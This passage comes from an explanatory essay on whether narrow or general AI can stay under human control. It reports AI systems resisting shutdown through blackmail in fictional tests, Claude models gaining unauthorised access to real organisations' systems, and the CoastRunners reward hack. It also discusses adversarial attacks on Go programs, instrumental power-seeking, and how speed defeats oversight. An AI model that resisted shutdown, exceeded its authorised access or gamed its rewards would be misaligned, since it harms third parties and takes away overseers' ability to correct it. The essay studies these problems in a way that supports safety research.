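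This criticism applies less to Aguirre's version, because his definitions of narrow and weak systems don't mention control. An engineer could apply those definitions first and then investigate whether people can control the systems that meet them. His definition of a passive system is less independent of control, since it describes AI that can do very little without direct human involvement and control. The criticism applies most clearly when a general, autonomous system qualifies as a tool because somebody has guaranteed its limits.

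Another commenter pointed out that a controllable tool can help build an uncontrollable system, since a helpful enough assistant could write the code for one on request. Tegmark agreed that standards should ban fully unrestricted assistants, but he would allow more limited ones.

### Scientist AI, a general system without goals

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) sets out Scientist AI, the main proposal for AI that is general but not an agent. Bengio and his colleagues accept that building less general systems is an obvious way to reduce the risk, but they also want the benefits of general AI.

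Their account of agency also has three parts, which differ from Aguirre's:

- Intelligence is the ability to acquire knowledge and reason with it. It covers both generality and capability, so a narrow system is one with limited intelligence.
- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A person with locked-in syndrome may be highly intelligent but has almost none.
- Goal-directedness is preferring one outcome to another. A chess program has it because it prefers winning to losing. An image classifier trained only to give accurate probabilities does not.

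Bengio and colleagues argue that an AI could escape human control in the ways they fear only if it had intelligence, goals and the means to act, so removing any one of these would prevent most such cases. Scientist AI would keep its intelligence but have no goals, and the only kind of action it could take would be to report probabilities.

A language model learns to predict what people would write, whereas Scientist AI would estimate whether statements are true. If Scientist AI's data contained the sentence "AI will never surpass humans", it would treat as fact only that somebody wrote this. It would treat the sentence's truth as one possible reason it was written, alongside others such as the writer's intentions.

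The design has two parts. A world model generates theories that could explain the data, each a set of statements about causes and effects. It weights a theory in proportion to:

2^(−length of the theory in bits) × probability of the data if the theory is true

Short theories get more weight, as simple environments do in Legg and Hutter's formula, and so do theories that fit the data well. An inference machine then takes a question X and a possible answer Y, and estimates the probability of Y by averaging over the theories:

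P(Y | X) = Σ P(T | data) × P(Y | X, T)

T is a theory, and P(T | data) is its weight after scaling all the weights to add up to 1.

For example, suppose two theories fit the data equally well but imply different risks that a new drug is dangerous. One is 20 bits long and implies a 1% risk. The other is 22 bits long and implies a 60% risk. The shorter theory gets four times the weight, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the estimated risk is 0.8 × 1% + 0.2 × 60% = 12.8%. A system that used only the shorter theory would report 1%. Bengio and colleagues see averaging over theories as a major safety advantage, because ordinary training often leaves a network overconfident in one of several equally good explanations.

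No computer could list every theory, so a neural network would have to learn to approximate the average across them. The world model could generate much of the network's training data. Bengio and colleagues compare this to Go, whose rules fit on a page of code even though playing well requires a large network. A program can use the rules to generate as many practice games as the available computing power allows. The comparison slightly understates the difficulty, because the developers know the rules of Go, whereas Scientist AI would have to learn the rules of the world.

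They propose three uses. As a research tool, the system would suggest experiments that best distinguish between competing theories, and people would carry them out. As a guardrail, it would estimate the probability that an action proposed by another AI would cause harm, under every plausible interpretation of the safety rules, and block the action if the probability was too high. Finally, it would help researchers find out whether anyone can build a safe superintelligent agent. They would not want to ask an agent that question, because its own goals might influence its answer.

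The guardrail is meant to be at least as cognitively capable as the AI it guards, so guarding a general agent requires another general system rather than a narrow one.

### Objections to Scientist AI

The most practical objection is that anyone with access could turn Scientist AI into an agent. A short program could repeatedly ask it what an agent would do next to achieve some goal, carry out the answer and feed back the results. Bengio and colleagues describe this method and accept that people could also misuse the answers directly, for example to design biological weapons. They propose a second copy of the system as a guardrail, security around access, and laws. But Aguirre's autonomy test includes what people can easily make a system do, so Scientist AI would probably not count as passive unless those protections held.

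A system that only answers questions can still influence the world through the people who read its answers. A forecast that a candidate will lose might cause the loss. If developers rewarded the system for accuracy over the long term, it could do better by giving answers that make the world more predictable. Bengio and colleagues would therefore train it on a fixed set of data, with no feedback from the effects of its answers, and give it no memory between questions. Users could also ask it to predict what would happen if nobody saw its answer.

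That last method can fail when a question assumes something the system considers impossible. No correct probability exists in that case, so any answer would satisfy the training objective, and a hidden preference could affect the answer without being penalized in training. The proposal is to reject such questions, along with those whose assumptions are extremely improbable.

Bengio and colleagues think an agent is still unlikely to arise inside the system, partly because a theory with a hidden agenda would be longer. Ten extra bits would make it 1,024 times less probable. This is a good argument about an ideal calculation, but the real system would be a neural network that only approximates it and could have flaws that the ideal lacks. They expect the errors to shrink as computing power grows, but the guarantee holds only in the limit. In 2025 they acknowledged that researchers had tried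 the relevant methods only on short theories in particular fields, and had not yet shown that the methods would work at the scale of leading models.

### LawZero's work since 2025

In June 2025, Bengio launched LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit, to develop the idea, with $40 million from philanthropic backers, according to Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?* (2026). LawZero lists the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre directs, among its early donors.

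LawZero's main publication so far is a formal safety argument from July 2026. In it, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, require training to be "consequence-invariant". Developers may never reward a predictor, or choose one version over another, because of what its predictions cause after release. If this and several other conditions hold, then:

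probability that training produces a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R

R is the highest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group, where each group contains all possible predictors that do equally well on the training objective. C is the largest factor by which training could multiply that fraction. If R were one in a billion and C were a thousand, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

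Bengio and colleagues argue that R is tiny because a dangerous predictor would have to get past its guardrail by underestimating harm in a coordinated way across many questions, and very few predictors would do this by chance. They argue that C is small because consequence-invariant training never rewards such a pattern. They have not measured either number. Much of the disagreement about Scientist AI is about how large C is, since anyone who expects training to produce hidden goals by accident in effect expects C to be large.

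The argument covers only harm from the predictor's own hidden goals. It excludes misuse, mistakes caused by missing data, agents built on the predictor, and interactions between predictors. It also requires software that sorts raw text into facts and claims, but provides only a specification for it. It does not fully solve the problem of eliciting latent knowledge, which is getting a system to report what it actually "believes". In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio maintains that the system might withhold knowledge but would not lie.

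In another study on LawZero's research page, researchers disturbed an existing language model's internal activity while it processed one sentence, then asked it which sentence they had disturbed. Models with 8 to 32 billion weights could identify the sentence, often with perfect accuracy. Because developers use one of these disturbances in training, the researchers discuss whether a model might learn to recognise that it is being trained. This would be a problem for safety tests if the model then behaved differently.

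Bengio's aim has also widened. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, he said the same mathematics could be used to build an agent with similar guarantees. The predictor would then be a foundation for safe agents as well as an alternative to them.

### Which property control depends on

Karnofsky thinks control depends on a system's autonomy, not on how general or capable it is. Bengio and colleagues rely mainly on the system having no goals, and use the limit on its actions as a second protection. Tegmark relies on the guarantee, whatever properties the system has.

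Aguirre wants at least one of generality, capability and autonomy to be low, and worries most about autonomy. He told Clearer Thinking that autonomy and control are almost opposites, because control requires human input and autonomy is the ability to act without it. But he thinks extreme capability is enough to defeat control. Someone who thought and moved a thousand times faster than their boss would find it hard to stay under the boss's control even if they wanted to, because they would have to wait hours or days for each reply.

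None of these authors thinks a system must be narrow for people to control it. Aguirre regards narrowness as one of several ways to keep a system manageable, and Bengio and colleagues think narrow agents might be safe to operate if their abilities are limited enough. The case for choosing narrow AI in particular therefore also depends on narrowness being easier to build, check and preserve than passivity or a lack of goals.

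## The argument that narrow systems stay under control

Aguirre's case for narrow AI begins with the claim that people can keep it under control. He and other researchers give different reasons for this, which together make an argument with four premises:

1. A narrow system has a fixed scope, so it can surprise people only by its results.
2. Because the scope is fixed, developers can test the system under the conditions in which people will use it.
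3. A small, well-specified task makes it easier to prove mathematically that the system is safe.
4. Taking power from people requires many skills, most of which a narrow system lacks.

The premises about testing and proof depend on the premise about scope. The premise about skills could be true even if the other three were false, because an unreliable system that nobody understands may still lack the skills to take over anything.

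### Scope, behaviour and results

Aguirre separates three things about a system that people might fail to predict. Its scope is the range of domains it can affect, its behaviour is the sort of thing it does in them, and its results are its particular outputs. For a chess engine, the scope is chess, the behaviour is choosing legal moves, and a result is a single move, such as an unexpected queen sacrifice. He argues that with a narrow system, only the results are hard to predict.

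A good chess engine's moves have to be unpredictable, since anyone who could foresee them all could play as well as it does. Some systems are also unpredictable because they include randomness. Aguirre worries more about abilities that can emerge from training without anyone planning them. Narrow training should produce fewer of these, because a chess engine's training, for example, rewards only skill at chess.

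The software around the network is a firmer reason to expect the engine's scope to stay fixed. White has 20 legal moves at the start of a game, and the engine's output is one of them. Whatever its weights contain, it has no way to send an email. Engineers can check this limit by reading ordinary code, without interpreting the network. But the same limit would also constrain a general model connected only to a chessboard. The engine's scope is therefore predictable partly because its developers gave it so few actions, not only because its abilities are narrow.

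A system with few possible actions can still face a wide range of situations. A self-driving car can do little except steer, accelerate and brake, but it may have to do so around a fallen tree or a police officer directing traffic. Aguirre calls driving only nominally a narrow task. He notes that relatively small AI systems can drive fairly reliably, but that making them safe enough takes extensive knowledge of the real world.

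### What a clean test record shows

Suppose a hospital wants to test a system that reads chest X-rays. It picks 30,000 images at random from the kind the system will have to read, and the system gets every one right. If its true failure rate were 1 in 10,000, the chance of such a clean record would be:

(1 − 1/10,000)^30,000 ≈ 0.05

A higher failure rate would make the clean record even less likely, so the hospital can be 95% confident that the rate is below 1 in 10,000. Statisticians call the shortcut for this calculation the rule of three. After *n* independent tests without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3 ÷ *n*.

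In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) give the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without its test driver having to intervene. They conclude that its failure rate is probably below one per million miles. The confidence in that figure is only about 63%, and reaching 95% would take three million miles without an intervention.

The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble actual use. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that people might drive more aggressively around self-driving cars once they get used to them, and the million miles would then no longer represent actual driving conditions. Similarly, if 1% of the hospital's X-rays later come from a new scanner, and the system misreads all of those, its overall failure rate will be about 1 in 100. This is a hundred times the limit the hospital calculated, even though there was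 nothing wrong with the test.

A fixed scope helps here because the hospital can list its scanners and repeat the test when it buys another, whereas nobody can list everything that can happen on a road. The method also fails against an attacker, who will look for the rare inputs that random testing is likely to miss.

Engineers can get stronger limits by combining components. If two sensors each miss one pedestrian in 1,000, and their failures are independent, both will miss the same pedestrian only once in a million. Dalrymple and colleagues describe this as a standard technique in safety engineering. But independence is hard to achieve, since fog could blind two cameras at once.

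### What researchers can prove

A test covers only the cases that somebody tried, while a proof can cover every possible case. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems to come with such guarantees, which they would produce from three components:

- A **safety specification** states mathematically which effects are acceptable.
- A **world model** describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings.
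- A **verifier** produces a proof that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or an upper limit on the probability that it doesn't.

The guarantee depends on the accuracy of the world model. If a model of a road leaves out ice, the car can slide on ice even when the proof about its brakes contains no errors.

Narrow tasks can make the first two components much easier to write. The rules of chess are a complete model of the game, and "never play an illegal move" is a simple specification. A rule that a system must never harm a person requires formal definitions of harm and causation, which Dalrymple and colleagues say are hard to write in general. *On the creation of narrow AI* (Michaud, Parker-Sartori and Tegmark, 2025) suggests that narrow systems may be easier to verify, although its experiments concern how to build such systems and don't test this.

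But proving that a system does its task correctly can be hard even when the task is simple. The rules of Go fit on a page, and the requirement "never lose from a winning position" takes only a line. However, Go has about 10¹⁷² possible positions, so nobody can calculate perfect play, let alone prove that a network achieves it.

Researchers have proved useful properties of some real networks. A well-known 2017 study examined ACAS Xu, an experimental system that advises unmanned aircraft how to avoid collisions. The system used 45 small networks, each with five inputs and 300 artificial neurons. A team at Stanford proved, for instance, that certain networks would never advise "no danger" when another aircraft was straight ahead and approaching. Using the same method, the team also found inputs for which some of the networks broke a safety requirement. For image classifiers, researchers can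 often prove that small enough changes to a particular picture will not alter its label.

These proofs cover small networks or small regions around known inputs. They don't show that a car's vision system will recognise every pedestrian, and it is hard to see how a proof could, because nobody can define mathematically which arrangements of pixels show a pedestrian.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) expect that most powerful systems with safety proofs will not be neural networks, whose inner workings look far too messy to verify. They propose that developers train a network to discover how to do a task, use AI to turn what it learned into ordinary code, and attach a proof that the code meets a specification written by people. The computer would check the proof before running the code. Checking a proof takes little computation, even when finding it was extremely hard,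 and nobody has to trust the AI that found it.

People have done this without AI for entire programs, including seL4, the core of an operating system, but only with enormous effort. In 2023 Tegmark and Omohundro thought the hard steps were writing the code and finding the proof, and expected AI to take them over. AI has since become very good at writing computer-checked proofs. The remaining difficulty lies more in getting the knowledge out of the network and deciding what to prove. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) illustrates this difficulty with a physicist who could write a program to steer a rocket but could not write down how they recognise their own mother. It also notes that a guarantee can apply to only some parts of a system. Engineers might prove that a car brakes whenever its vision network reports a pedestrian, but have no proof that the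 network will report one.

World models also remain a research problem. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents formally analysable learned models as a goal for the next generation of agents, and cites early results such as world models whose error can be measured. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that accurate predictions are not enough to show that a model is safe, because errors in what a system observes or remembers can still lead to unsafe decisions.

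Some researchers doubt that proofs will ever work for complex systems. *On Controllability of AI* (2020) quotes Goertzel, who suspects that a provably safe AGI would need infeasible computing power and adds that a proof based on current physics might become irrelevant when our understanding of physics changes. These objections are much weaker for a collision-avoidance network with five inputs.

Tegmark and Omohundro are writing about AGI, and they call proof the only path to controlling it. If they are right, people could also use proof to control general systems, and there would be less reason to insist on narrow ones. Verification favours narrow AI only if proofs are feasible for small tasks but not for large ones. This is roughly true today, but better methods could change it.

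### Whether taking power requires many skills

Michaud and colleagues offer a more speculative reason to prefer narrow systems. They argue that operating autonomously in the world takes a wide range of skills, so people may be less likely to lose control if they rely on a collection of narrow tools.

The argument is plausible for a particular system such as a Go program. To stop its owner from switching it off, the program would need some representation of the computer it runs on and the person at the switch, as well as a way to interfere, such as copying itself to another machine or persuading somebody to help. Training on board positions teaches it none of this, and it can only output moves.

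Dalrymple and colleagues use the example of a chess grandmaster beating a novice to illustrate why superior intelligence is dangerous. Chess also illustrates why breadth matters, because the best engines beat every grandmaster but have gained no power over anyone. Dalrymple and colleagues attribute humanity's dominance over other species mainly to its ability to make and carry out complex plans to reshape its environment. Such plans usually draw on many skills at once.

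Nobody has established which skills a system needs to escape human control, and this is the argument's weak point. Tegmark and Omohundro list several relevant skills that language models already showed in 2023, including writing code, planning attacks, deceiving and manipulating people. A system might need all of these or only one or two, especially if people supplied the rest, willingly or not.

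A system may well need broad abilities to take power, but even a very narrow program can escape control if it can copy itself. In 1988 a graduate student, Robert Morris, released the Morris worm, a small program that copied itself from computer to computer across the early internet. It spread much faster than he had intended and disrupted thousands of machines. The worm was not AI and could do almost nothing except spread, yet for a short time nobody could shut it down everywhere.

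### The boat race and the Go programs

In 2016 researchers at OpenAI trained an agent to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that an agent with a high score would also race well. The agent found a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing and drove in circles, hitting them over and over. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and never finished the race, but on average it scored about 20% more than human players.

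The agent only ever steered a boat in a game, as the researchers expected, but they did not expect the way it behaved. This counts against the claim that narrow systems surprise people only by their results. It also complicates Aguirre's view that developers can devise a score for nearly any well-defined task, since the score may define a different task from the one they had in mind. Dalrymple and colleagues regard this gap between specification and intention as a general difficulty, seen in many AI systems. In this case, though, anyone watching the boat could see the problem and change the score.

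The weakness in Go programs took much longer to find. Aguirre names AlphaGo as an example of AI that is capable, narrow and very controllable. KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, learns in a similar way, by playing against itself. From 2019 many enthusiasts and professionals played against it and used it to analyse their games. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a second program solely to beat it. This attacker played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could look up what the copy's network would do in any position, but could not see its weights.

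The first attack led KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. The attacker won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead. A simple rule about when KataGo could pass stopped this, and the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

Wang and colleagues then trained a new attacker against the repaired version, using about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo. The attacker let KataGo build a large ring of stones, then surrounded the ring and captured it. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, often until one move before the capture. The attacker won 97% of games against KataGo at a superhuman setting. It still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which can take more than an hour on a good home computer. Yet the attacker lost to human amateurs.

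People could also learn the trick. One of the researchers, a Go expert, used it without a computer's help to beat a top-ranked KataGo bot in more than 90% of games, and won even after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In ordinary play, KataGo has the advantage. Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, received a two-stone head start when he beat it two games to one in July 2026, according to a Chinese news report, ifeng's *受让两子，世界排名第一韩国棋手赢了AI* (2026).

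KataGo's developers began adding ring positions to its training in December 2022. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence and two others in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*. One of these two alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. The other replaced KataGo's type of network, which builds up its view of the board from small patches, with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly.

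| Defence | Wins for earlier attackers | Wins for a newly trained attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ring positions in training | None | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | A few percent | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | 78% |

The new attackers achieved these results against defenders that examined 65,536 positions per move. Most of the successful attacks were new versions of the ring. Tseng and colleagues also found a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and so loses a large area. This attack won 91% of games against a December 2023 version of KataGo, though it worked less well when KataGo searched further.

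Defending against an attack that doesn't change turned out to be easy, which matters for interpreting a later result. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined both types of network and cut the probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But they measured this on 24 games from the earlier research, not against an attacker trained to beat the new network. Tseng and colleagues think that training on a large enough collection of attacks might eventually protect a Go program fully. In their experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computing power as learning to resist them.

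The Go results count against the premise about testing. KataGo had an excellent record from years of ordinary games, but that record gave almost no evidence of how it would do against an opponent who was looking for a weakness. Using several programs would not have solved the problem either, because their failures were not independent. People beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and other strong programs with the same trick.

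### Whether the failures stay inside the task

The boat went round in circles inside a video game and KataGo lost at Go, but neither system gained a new ability or affected anything outside its task. These failures therefore don't refute Aguirre's claim about scope or the idea that a narrow system lacks the skills to take over. Aguirre also acknowledges that narrow systems may have exploitable weaknesses because they are narrow.

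How much this protects people depends on the task. Wang and colleagues warn that similar failures in automated trading or self-driving cars could have dire consequences. A car that misjudges an unusual junction may kill someone even though it is only driving. That accident would be a failure at the task, but some narrow systems can also do harm when they work exactly as intended.

A fixed scope is still useful in these cases because people know what kind of damage to prepare for. The owner of a trading program can limit how much money it handles, and a city can restrict driverless cars to certain streets and speeds. Choosing limits in advance is much harder when nobody knows which domains a system might affect.

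The examples also show that control comes in degrees. People could not predict KataGo's blunders, and repeated attempts to correct them only partly worked. But they could limit what it did and switch it off, which is enough for a Go program. Switching the system off is much less useful in a car, because the accident may be over before anyone can react.

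## The argument that general systems escape control

A general model connected only to a chessboard is as confined as a chess engine, so generality alone does not defeat control. The argument against general systems concerns what happens when they are also highly capable, and when people give them tools, goals and time to work alone. It has four premises:

1. Nobody can list in advance what a general system can do.
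2. Almost any long-term goal gives a system reasons to gain resources and avoid shutdown.
3. People cannot supervise a system that is faster and more capable than they are.
4. Current training does not reliably give a system the goals its developers chose.

Together, these premises describe a way people could lose control. Training leaves a system with a goal nobody intended, the system then has reasons to resist correction, and people cannot foresee or stop the resistance. The premise about training matters most, because a system with the intended goals would have little reason to resist.

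### Abilities that nobody listed

Developers find out what a language model can do largely by trying it. Elhage and colleagues wrote in 2021 that developers and users routinely discover new capabilities in large models, some of them problematic, even years after training. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) quotes the passage as part of the original case for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network.

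A general system can combine its skills, so testing each one separately would not be enough. A system with 100 skills has 4,950 pairs of skills and 161,700 groups of three. Most combinations are harmless, but nobody can test them all.

People often manage without a complete list, though. An employer can't list everything a new accountant is able to do, so the employer limits which bank accounts the accountant can use. Developers can likewise limit a model's tools, and can test for the abilities that worry them most. This works less well for a superhuman system. Employers know roughly which precautions are strong enough because they have a good idea of what people can do, but developers have no similar knowledge of a system that finds methods nobody has thought of.

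### Why most goals favour staying on

An instrumental goal is something an agent pursues because it helps with something else, as people pursue money. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom in 2012, that agents with very different final goals would share many instrumental ones, including self-preservation and gaining resources. The computer scientist Stuart Russell gives the example of a robot that has to fetch coffee. It can't fetch the coffee if somebody switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that even though nobody gave it a survival instinct.

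A simple count shows why the pattern might be common. Suppose an agent can end up in one of four states. One is "switched off", and the agent can reach the other three only by staying on. If its goal is equally likely to favour any of the four, staying on is the better choice for three goals out of four. With 99 states available to an agent that stays on, the share rises to 99%. In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved more generally that, in many environments, the best strategy for most possible goals is to keep more options open.

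The weakness of this reasoning is that developers don't pick goals at random. A goal such as "answer this question by noon" gives an agent little reason to acquire a factory. An agent could also rank "switched off when people ask" above everything else. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define a property of this kind, "shutdown instructability", and prove that an agent with it would shut down appropriately, preserve people's autonomy and avoid harming its user. This gives developers a property to aim for, but they would still have to train a real system to have it.

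Even an agent with a bad goal may do better by cooperating. Suppose it can achieve 60% of its goal by working with people. If it resists them, it achieves all of the goal with probability *p* and otherwise none. Resistance then pays only if:

*p* × 100% > 60%

A weak system with a 1% chance of escaping control should cooperate, while a stronger one with a 90% chance should not. A weak system's good behaviour is therefore poor evidence of how a much stronger system with the same goal would behave.

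Christian Tarsney's *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) also finds that the prediction depends on an agent's prospects. Tarsney concludes that there is some truth in the idea that agents with many different goals would seek power as a means to them. But the idea may not predict much, because we often can't tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. It predicts more about agents with a good chance of gaining almost absolute power.

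*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that people would use their power to disable or correct an AGI with the wrong goals, which gives such a system a reason to take that power away. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) suggests that an agent could come to value power for its own sake if gaining it repeatedly coincided with reward during training. But the paper calls its premises about power-seeking "plausible but not certain".

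So far, AI models have shown more evidence of short-term instrumental behaviour than of long-term plans. In a 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic said it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals, but it had seen the model willing to act against its developers' intentions in order to complete a task.

### The slow chief executive

Aguirre's *Control Inversion* (November 2025) makes the fullest case about supervision. It sets five requirements for meaningful human control: people must be able to understand the system, change its goals, set limits on its behaviour, override its decisions and shut it down in an emergency. He argues that people could not meet these requirements with superintelligence, and that it would therefore absorb human power instead of adding to it as a tool does.

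His central analogy is a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of the company. While the executive sleeps for eight hours, nearly 17 days pass at the company. The staff may all mean well, but they can't wait days for every answer. Jack Clark, who co-founded Anthropic, explains in *Import AI 435* (2025) that they would find ways to route decisions around the executive and run the company themselves. He finds the analogy "quite persuasive".

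Aguirre gives three arguments for this. The first is that control is adversarial, so people would be competing against a system that is faster and better at strategy. This argument assumes that the system's goals conflict with theirs, so it depends on the premise about training. The second is that even a perfectly aligned system, one with the goals and values people intended, would think too fast and in too much depth for people to have much meaningful control over it. The third is that competition and the savings from delegation push companies to weaken their controls.

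The analogy leaves out an important difference between software and a company. Operators can make a program stop after each step and wait, whereas a company's staff and customers carry on. Stock exchanges already halt trading automatically when prices move too fast, although no person could follow each trade. But if a system takes one minute over a step that a person needs 50 minutes to check, checking every step leaves it idle about 98% of the time. Aguirre's argument from speed therefore depends heavily on his argument from competition, because people could keep a fast system under control if they were willing to give up most of its speed.

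People could instead have other AI systems do the checking, or check only the results, as they can with a computer-checked proof. Few decisions in business or government come with a comparable proof. Monitoring is also becoming harder because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

In *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, Manheim and Homewood (2025) distinguish control, which operates before or during an action, from oversight, which can also come afterwards. Speed is a much bigger problem for control than for oversight, because people can still examine what a fast system did after it has acted. By then, however, the damage may be permanent.

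In *Control Inversion*, Aguirre allows that developers might be able to control superintelligence with formally verified systems, built with extreme care and expanded gradually. But he thinks this would require a near-complete reversal of current priorities, and that superintelligence is much closer than the means to control it.

### What the impossibility proofs cover

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, draws on results from several fields to argue that people cannot fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments is a paradox in which an AI ordered to disobey breaks the order whether it obeys or not, so it cannot be fully obedient.

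The mathematical argument supposes that a checker could always determine correctly whether a given program will ever do harm. For any harmless program P, one can build a new program that runs P and then does something harmful. The new program does harm exactly when P finishes, so the checker could determine whether any such P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this in every case. If one could, somebody could write a program that obtains the prediction about itself and then does the opposite.

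Rice's theorem extends the result to every property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack. For any such property, no general method can decide, for every program, whether the program has it.

These results are correct, but they aren't an argument against AGI in particular, because Rice's theorem covers arbitrary programs, including narrow ones. No method can decide, for every possible chess program, whether it always plays legal moves, yet engineers can easily write a chess program that does. They have also proved facts about particular systems, including the seL4 operating-system core and the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. A checker that is allowed to answer "I can't tell" is consistent with the theorem. Developers could use only the programs that pass, though this would mean rejecting some safe ones.

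The paradox about disobedience has the same fault, since it applies equally to a human soldier. Haider, in *The Impossibility of AI Containment*, defines "complete control" of AGI as full predictability and total adherence to safety requirements, and argues that it is unattainable. By that standard, nobody completely controls a good chess engine either, because its strength depends on moves its users can't predict.

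Yampolskiy has a better argument that involves no paradox. He imagines a passenger who tells a self-driving car to stop. The car could stop at once in the middle of a motorway, wait for a safe place, or work out that the passenger needs a toilet and drive to one. It could even decide where the passenger ought to go. Each option relies more on the car's judgement and less on the passenger's instructions than the one before. This trade-off between safety and human control gets more serious as people hand over decisions they understand less well. It doesn't make control impossible, but Yampolskiy is right that nobody has formally established that people can control AGI.

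### Whether training gives a system the intended goals

In February 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues reported an effect they named emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 programming examples in which a user asked for ordinary code and the answer contained a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions it gave misaligned answers, such as that AI should enslave humans, about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none.

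They also trained a model on the same flawed code, but with requests in which the user asked for it for a computer security class. This model showed almost none of the effect, so the code itself was not the cause. A plausible explanation is that training on secretly flawed code made the model behave more like the sort of character who would write it, even in its other answers. OpenAI researchers later found that training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore normal behaviour.

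The researchers chose the questions and deliberately trained the model on bad answers, so the 20% figure does not estimate the rate in ordinary use. The effect was also weaker in some other models. But the result supports the premise about training, because nobody had trained the model to say anything about enslaving humans. The effect also depends on generality. Training a chess network on bad moves would make it worse at chess, but could not change its opinions about humanity because it has none.

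Developers can use the same spillover to improve a model. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) worked on a problem they had found in Claude 4. In fictional tests, models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid shutdown, sabotaged research or framed somebody for a crime. They concluded that the main cause was that safety training had consisted mostly of conversations and hardly covered situations in which the model acts through tools.

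Their experiments gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of extra training and measured how often it misbehaved, averaged over the three tests:

| Extra training | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| About 10,000 similar situations in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar situations in which it also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
| A larger set of the same kind | About 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas of their own | About 1% |

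Training on the advice worked as well as training on the largest set of explained examples, even though the advice contained about one twenty-eighth as much text and never put the AI itself in a dilemma. The model trained on the advice also did best on a separate automated assessment. The quality of the answers mattered a great deal, as misbehaviour rose to 19% when the researchers left out a final step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution for the model.

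In other experiments, they trained models on documents about that constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. This cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The benefits persisted through later reinforcement learning.

These results count against the strongest version of the premise, that developers cannot shape a model's goals beyond the cases they train on, but they don't establish that developers can do so reliably. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved a perfect score of zero on the tests, but Kutasov and colleagues note that they cannot rule out harmful behaviour in situations they didn't test. They also call the alignment of superintelligent models an unsolved problem. Seven months later Lindsey, who works on interpretability at Anthropic, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow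 contexts.

Developers who expect alignment to work well enough are relying on it to keep improving. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged that Anthropic's models of summer 2025 posed a "very low, but not fully negligible" risk of contributing to a later catastrophe through misaligned autonomous actions. Karnofsky, who proposed tool AI in 2012, was a co-author.

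AI may also speed up the research. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents develop training methods against ten known problems, including deception and flattery. The best methods reduced all ten and still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. They also beat the methods of 28 experienced human researchers, who each had up to eight hours. But Chen and colleagues chose problems that public tests can already measure. The argument about escape mainly concerns failures that nobody yet knows how to measure, including those of a system that behaves well because it is being tested.

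### What Claude did outside the tests

In 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network as a hacking exercise. The institute had deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards that Anthropic adds to its public models were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

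Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four other cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. Claude had been told that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the open internet. One of these cases dates from January, and Anthropic did not find it until August. The company then searched about 481 million records of its models' activity for more cases. An automatic scan picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed, and the search found no other case as serious. A person who spent one minute on each of the records Claude reviewed would need about 77 years of full-time work. Anthropic therefore already depends on AI to supervise AI, which is consistent with the premise about supervision.

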